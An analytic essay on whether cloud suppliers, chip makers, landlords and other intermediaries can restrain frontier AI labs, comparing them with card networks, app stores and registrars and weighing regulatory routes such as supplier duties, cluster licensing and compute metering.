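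Even so, Apple's threat to xAI is the kind of evidence that is missing for compute. Apple privately threatened to withhold a service xAI depended on over harm to the public, and xAI changed its product. The threat became known only because senators had asked about it. Owning its data centres did not protect xAI, because Apple was threatening its access to customers.

Apple only partly succeeded. In April, NBC documented dozens more sexualised images of people who had not consented, made in the previous month, though far fewer than in January. Restricting an image tool is also a much smaller concession for a lab than abandoning its best model would be.

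Google kept Grok in its store. Neither 9to5Mac nor The Next Web describes a reply from Google to the senators, so it is unclear whether Google made a similar threat. Both stores were still offering the app in December 2026, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026). Sherman works for UltraViolet, a women's rights group campaigning for the app's removal.

The stores also struggle to enforce their ban on smaller "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* reported finding 135 such apps using test accounts for a 13-year-old. The apps had been downloaded 5.5 billion times and had earned $3.9 billion. The revenue figure probably overstates the trade in fake nudes, because with that many downloads, many of the apps must be general image editors.

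Some developers add the undressing feature after the app has passed review, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). Apple calls this "bait-and-switch". MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026) reports that Apple told the Guardian it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the researchers' report, and had acted at once against others that broke its rules. The senators have given both companies until 9 December to explain how they vet these tools. Anyone reviewing frontier models would also face the difficulty that a product can change after it passes review.

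### Domain registrars and Cloudflare

A domain name, such as example.com, lets people find a website without knowing the numerical address of the machine it runs on. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, coordinates the system. It has contracts with registries, which manage endings such as .com, and with registrars, which sell names to the public. A registrar or registry can put a name on hold, and browsers then can't find the site by that name. The hold doesn't affect the site's machines or files, and the owner can use another name.

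The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, lost several registrars in quick succession after it mocked a woman killed at the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017. Its registrar, GoDaddy, gave it 24 hours to leave. The site moved to Google's registrar, which cancelled the registration the same day. It then tried a series of country-code domains and lost many of them, but it kept coming back and remained available through Tor, software that reaches sites without ordinary domain names.

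Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of malicious traffic, dropped the Daily Stormer on 16 August. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, but he said publicly that nobody should have that power.

In August 2019 Cloudflare dropped the message board 8chan after a gunman posted there and then killed 23 people in El Paso. The board was mostly offline for three months and returned under a new name. In September 2022 the company cited an immediate threat to life and dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed transgender people. Three days earlier it had argued publicly that it shouldn't withdraw security services over content it found offensive. Kiwi Farms also lost other suppliers, but it too came back.

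### Five points of comparison

The compute figures come from the suppliers' 2026 results and the earlier illustration of a lab replacing a very large block of chips.

| | Card networks | App stores | Registrars | Compute suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue at stake | Tiny | Tiny for most apps | A few dollars a year for each name | Under 2% to about a third for one lab |
| Number of substitutes | Many processors, but few networks | Two main stores, plus websites | Hundreds | A handful large enough for a frontier lab |
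| Time to switch | Almost five months for Civitai, for part of its business | Almost five years for Fortnite on American iPhones | Hours or days | Perhaps six months |
| Written rule for everyone | Yes, across each network | Yes, within each store | Yes for malware and phishing, rarely for other conduct | No, since labs negotiate their own terms |
| Intermediary's own liability | Some, and growing | Limited, but officials are testing it | Little | Little that is specific to a lab's conduct |

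The revenue gap is enormous. Pornhub's parent company took in about $460 million in 2018, while people spent $8.8 trillion on Visa cards in the company's 2020 financial year. Had every dollar of Pornhub's parent's revenue gone through Visa, it would have made up

*$460 million ÷ $8.8 trillion ≈ 0.005%*

of what Visa handled. Microsoft gets about 11% of its revenue from OpenAI. A card network can drop almost any merchant without its shareholders noticing, and no law can make a frontier lab that small a customer.

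A law could reduce the supplier's losses, though. Suppose it let a regulator order a suspension of up to three months and required the lab to keep paying rent. On the earlier figures, the lab would lose $7.5 billion of revenue, while the supplier would lose no rent. The law could also protect the supplier from claims for breach of contract.

Compute already looks like a chokepoint, at least during a shortage, because it has few substitutes and switching suppliers is slow. But compute suppliers have no equivalent of the payment network that sets rules for banks. If Amazon refuses a lab, Google can still serve it, and may already do so. A law that bound every supplier would have the same effect as a network's rules, without the antitrust risk of an agreement among competitors.

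Liability may be the easiest feature to add, and it seems to make companies act quickly. In July 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss Visa from a lawsuit brought by a woman whose abuse as a child had appeared on Pornhub. Within a week Visa suspended payments for advertising on the site. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps (Tate (2026), *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple removed several soon afterwards (Pal (2026), *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). The natural counterpart for compute is to fine suppliers that knowingly serve a lab that has defied a regulator. But vague liability for whatever a customer's model might do could also frighten suppliers away from harmless start-ups.

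Card networks and app stores also have penalties milder than cutting off service. A card network can impose fines, and Apple can reject an update to an app while leaving the existing version on sale. A compute contract could include fines, but a review like Apple's would require the supplier to examine the lab's model, and the supplier may be the lab's competitor. An independent inspector could instead examine the model and tell the supplier only whether it had passed.

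### Censorship without a hearing

Many people think private companies already have too much of this power. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* points out that the games Steam and itch.io restricted were legal in the United States. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* distinguishes Civitai's models, which people used to harm real women, from the creative work that itch.io hid overnight. Developers had no hearing, and they could not easily tell where to appeal because Mastercard and the processors disagreed about who had made the decision. Enforcement can also be erratic. In a survey by the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of workers and businesses reported a ban from Stripe, which was meanwhile handling payments for AI sites that produced non-consensual pornography, according to 404 Media's *Stripe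 Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*.

Part of this objection applies poorly to compute. A rule confined to frontier labs would affect a few very rich companies with excellent lawyers, and it could cover whether a lab had tested a model without restricting what anyone may say or draw. The complaint about hearings applies fully. Written reasons and a quick appeal to a court or regulator would address much of it, but a lab whose supplier decides not to renew has neither today.

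Governments can use private companies to do what the law bars them from doing directly. In 2015 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the classified advertising site Backpage within days of a letter from the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois. A federal appeals court ruled that the sheriff's threats had violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed the principle in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association. These rulings help when an official puts a threat in writing and the victim can afford to sue. In October 2025 Apple and Google removed apps for reporting sightings of immigration officers, under pressure from the Trump administration. The three senators contrasted these removals with the stores' slow response to Grok.

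Cloudflare said that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to stop protecting human rights groups, often quoting its own reasons back to it. A compute supplier that cut off one lab on safety grounds could expect similar requests.

People also worry about campaigners, because a small group that persuades one payment company can change what everyone can buy. But outside pressure also exposed the abuse on Pornhub and led the senators to question Apple about Grok. A company can reasonably accept evidence from campaigners and still decide each case by a published standard.

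The US government has moved against such refusals in banking. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, an order telling bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had closed accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful business. Its supporters argue that a bank account is too important for a bank to close out of disapproval. Critics can answer that the order is also government pressure on private companies, and that a bank may have honest reasons to avoid a risky customer.

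The order covers financial services and does not mention cloud computing. If Congress applied the same principle to compute, a supplier could still refuse a lab that had broken the law, but could no longer refuse one for reckless conduct that was legal.

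## What changes when a lab runs its own data centres

Anthropic is moving towards data centres of its own but will own very little of them. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partner companies provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute inside. Forlini reports that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. That averages about $2.1 billion a month, compared with the $3.3 billion a month Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

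In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of custom-built data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a young cloud company (Anthropic, 2025). The first Direct facility began operating in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, which quotes Anthropic as aiming "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". The lab can therefore owe many years of rent on a building before it has arranged a supply of chips.

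### Who could still refuse

Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie (2026) announced in August, will be Anthropic's landlord at some future sites. Its owners are GIC, one of Anthropic's shareholders, and funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian financial group. Theseus will develop and operate the sites and lease them to Anthropic, which just pays rent, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026).

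A landlord's refusal would cost the landlord surprisingly little compared with what it would cost the lab. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, puts recent deals for rented compute on Nvidia's newest chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year, and a building with power at about $2 million. Take a 300-megawatt site, and suppose the lab earns two dollars for every dollar the compute would cost in the cloud, as in the earlier illustration. If someone shuts the site, the monthly losses are:

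| Who shuts the site | Rent that company gives up | Revenue the lab loses | Rent the lab saves | Lab's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that owns everything | $400m | $800m | $400m | $400m |
| A landlord that owns only the building | $50m | $800m | $50m | $750m |

A lab loses more when a landlord cuts it off than when a cloud company does, because it still has to pay for chips it cannot use. The lab's loss is fifteen times the landlord's lost income, whereas a cloud company loses as much as the lab. If we count only rent, a lab that leaves the cloud therefore faces a more believable threat from its landlord than it did from the cloud company.

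The law removes most of a landlord's leverage over a lab. Leases usually let a landlord evict a tenant for unpaid rent or property damage, but not for training a dangerous model. A landlord that locked out a paying tenant could owe damages far larger than the rent, and its lenders would object long before it did so. A landlord also has less reason than a cloud company to know what the lab is doing, because it charges for space and power rather than chip-hours.

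The company that operates a site is closest to the cloud company's old position, because its staff control the power and cooling and could stop the machines in minutes. But Fluidstack is poorly placed to defy Anthropic. Investors valued it at $7.5 billion in July 2026 (ServerNews, *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд*, 2026), less than a sixth of the $50 billion project it shares with Anthropic. If the landlord is a separate company, Anthropic could presumably also replace the operator without moving the chips.

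A chip maker normally cannot switch off chips it has already delivered, though a company that leases them out can repossess them if the lab stops paying. The chip maker's main leverage is that it can refuse future orders. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If a lab's total needs grew at that rate, its current chips would meet only a quarter of them in a year. A refusal to sell would therefore harm even a lab that owned all its data centres, though the effect would take months.

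Anthropic may come to depend on fewer chip companies as it leaves the cloud. 22V Research estimates that custom chips from Broadcom will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing fleet by the end of the decade. Broadcom has little reason to use that position to restrain the lab, because it has guaranteed most of the debt on chips that another company leases to Anthropic.

Anthropic's own lenders would have the least effect. If Broadcom stopped accepting notes in place of chip rent, Anthropic would have to pay in money, and it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The share sale it was preparing in November would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion at the prices in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

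A lab that runs its own data centres depends more on the lenders who finance its landlords. A developer borrows against the lab's promise to pay rent, and a lender that doubts the promise may want a richer company to guarantee it. *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, which relays reports by Reuters and The Information, describes talks about whether Google would guarantee Anthropic's leases on more than a gigawatt of capacity. It is unclear whether Google agreed, but Global Data Center Hub confirms that some of Anthropic's cloud and chip partners have provided money or credit support for its build-out. A cloud company could therefore lose Anthropic as a customer and still be able to delay its next data centre by refusing to guarantee the lease.

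Anthropic also plans to generate electricity from gas at some sites. A regulator could delay such a site by withholding an air pollution permit, but only on environmental grounds.

Labs therefore supply their own computing power to varying degrees. Anthropic Direct spreads a cloud customer's dependence over several companies, each with less to withhold or a weaker right to withhold it. Even Google and SpaceX buy chips and power from others. Anthropic is also keeping its cloud contracts. If the $125.2 billion is part of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Rijo reports, it is about 14% of the total.

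### OpenAI's buildings and chips

OpenAI is pursuing a similar strategy, according to 22V Research. Its largest known step is the Ohio lease, for a site that other companies will operate and equip. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI still had signed computing contracts with other companies worth about $730 billion in mid-November, so it too will rent for years.

OpenAI is also designing its own chips. In October 2025, it and Broadcom announced a plan to install ten gigawatts of them between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. OpenAI would then need Nvidia less, but it would depend on Broadcom to develop the chips and on a manufacturer such as TSMC to produce them. Broadcom also helps Google make chips that Anthropic uses. If these plans succeed, a few chip companies will have contracts with several frontier labs at once, and will be better able to refuse those labs than any company that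 rents them computing power.

### Were the renters more constrained?

At first sight, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, accept more scrutiny than Google DeepMind and xAI, whose parent companies own theirs. This is the pattern to expect if renting exposes a lab to outside pressure.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The company can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports.

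OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Google and SpaceX do not appear to have announced anything comparable.

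The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the labs' safety practices in December 2025, and the labs that rent computing power did better here too. The table adds any well-known 2025 model whose developer published its safety report late or not at all.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Mostly rents | Mostly rents | Parent owns | Parent owns |
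| Evaluators with inside access, 2026 | METR | METR and three others | None known | None known |
| Institute's grade, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D |
| Late or missing safety report, 2025 | None known | None for GPT-4.1 | Three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six weeks late for Grok 4 |
| Safety chapter of the EU's voluntary AI code | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| White House commitments, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Google | Yes, through SpaceX |

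The labs differ little in their commitments to governments. xAI accepted only the safety chapter of the EU code, while the others accepted all of it, but the safety chapter is the relevant one here. The renters do slightly better in the remaining rows. Google's grade was much closer to Anthropic's than to xAI's, so Google differed less from the renters than from xAI, the other owner.

Nobody has shown that a supplier caused any of this. No published account describes Amazon, Google or Microsoft asking Anthropic to admit METR, or Microsoft or Oracle asking OpenAI to admit its assessors. The timing also fits badly with the idea that dependence on suppliers made labs accept scrutiny, because they should then have accepted less of it as they became less dependent. OpenAI depended on its supplier most between 2019 and 2023, when Microsoft was pressing it for revenue. It admitted four assessors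 in 2026, after it had won the right to buy compute anywhere. Anthropic admitted METR shortly after it had begun signing contracts for its own data centres.

Other differences could explain the pattern at least as well:

- People worried about the dangers of AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. As new companies without data centres, they had to rent. Their origins could explain both the renting and the openness to scrutiny.
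- Anthropic has an unusual constitution. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic. Mowshowitz doubts that this body does much for AI safety in particular, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.
- Google has many other businesses, and Musk runs several companies at once. Either fact could affect how much a lab publishes, whoever owns its chips.
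- Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it reasons to look well run and a legal duty to disclose risks.

The comparison covers only four labs and there are at least four rival explanations, so it cannot isolate the effect of renting. A large effect is still hard to believe, because the only party that could have applied pressure is not known to have asked for anything.

A METR employee inside Anthropic can learn about tests, safeguards and internal plans that a cloud company's meters would never record. But unlike a supplier, METR has nothing to withhold except its good opinion. Bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can fine or close a bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it, and Anthropic could presumably let the arrangement lapse. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators unilaterally but would take other measures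 to slow frontier development only if the whole industry joined in.

### The case for keeping suppliers anyway

Cloud companies might be worth keeping as suppliers even if they never restrained a lab. A supplier holds a second set of records that the lab didn't write, and its engineers may see something alarming and report it. Governments could also give suppliers duties by law, including the four roles that Heim and colleagues proposed, without building a new system from nothing. Banks similarly did little to stop money laundering until governments required them to, but when the rules came, they already had the customers' names and payment records.

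The argument about records is the strongest of these. Ansari found that the American, European and British approaches to AI rules all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A cloud company's invoices could provide one, but Ansari notes that such records do not cover machines on a lab's own premises.

Anthropic's finances offer a rough test of how useful a second set of records is. Cape Fear Advisors found eighteen ties between Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic's prospectus and the partner's filings both name the other company in only four of them. Akamai disclosed its contract, but Anthropic's prospectus never names Akamai, so anyone who read only the prospectus would not have learned who the supplier was. Two records can also disagree. Amazon valued the notes it holds in Anthropic at $146.2 billion on 30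 September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day. The two companies probably used different methods, and a regulator comparing chip-hours from a lab and its supplier would need to set the method in advance.

Some of this second record survives when a lab leaves the cloud. The chip lessor knows how many chips it delivered, which sets an upper limit on the number of operations the lab could have performed. The site's operator can measure electricity use. The itemised bill disappears, because a lab on a fixed lease owes the same rent whether its chips are busy or idle. A government would have to collect this information from several companies, each with less reason than a cloud company to keep good records.

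In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Reaching that point could trigger additional safety rules under Anthropic's safety policy. Outsiders learned this because securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks, whether they rent or own their chips. No cloud company is known to have told the public anything as important about a frontier lab's progress. OpenAI, which has rented computing power for longer than Anthropic, has made no such filing.

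Preserving suppliers would leave a place to apply future law, but a law that covered only companies renting compute to others would miss in-house training, such as Google's, by labs that have stopped renting or never needed to. A government that wanted to oversee every frontier lab would also have to regulate companies that use their own compute, as Heim and colleagues proposed.

### What each route would need

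Regulating labs through their suppliers would need a new American statute, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal cover only foreign customers. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information about industry, but Heim and colleagues judge that this does not amount to a continuing system for sharing and checking records. They add that before suppliers could enforce anything, the government would have to settle when a developer may use compute at a given scale, how suppliers and regulators communicate, and who makes which decisions. Suppliers would also need a lawful way to add up a lab's usage across several clouds, and protection from breach-of-contract claims.

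Regulating owners directly would also need a statute, with duties that apply to whoever owns the machines, as the revoked cluster-reporting duties did. A regulator would need its own way to check what owners reported. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a register of who buys advanced chips, and licences for companies that run large clusters, as governments already require for some critical infrastructure. Where the lab and the owner are the same firm, they would consider making the operating licence or the supply of new chips conditional on compliance. Withholding new chips would work even against a lab that owned all the computing power it used, because it would still need the next generation of chips.

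Inspectors can check on a lab's own data centres without the lab's help. Power companies meter the electricity that large sites use, and Ansari reports that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Metering would be less useful if a site generated its own power from gas, although the gas supplier would have records. Neither power metering nor infrared imaging shows what the chips are doing.

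Meters inside the chips might. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors, they would take up at most:

*10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%*

Each block would allow a set amount of computation and then require a new licence. The obstacle is time, since nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Current chips already count their own operations, but their makers designed those counters to find faults. An owner could tamper with them, so they would suit a regulator dealing with a cooperative lab.

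The owner route covers more labs and does not depend on a supplier being willing to offend its largest customer. It is less independent, because the company being inspected also runs the machines and keeps the logs. A law could restore much of that independence by requiring an outside firm to read the power and network meters at every large site, rented or owned, and send the figures to the regulator. The firm would not need to own any chips, but it would need access to the building and protection from dismissal by the lab.

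The 2024 proposal's definition of a supplier might not have covered a landlord like Theseus, and a lab could have avoided a supplier's duties by splitting one cloud contract into a building lease and a chip lease. A definition based on the cluster, with a named company responsible for each, would cover Colossus 1, the Ohio campus and Google's own data centres.
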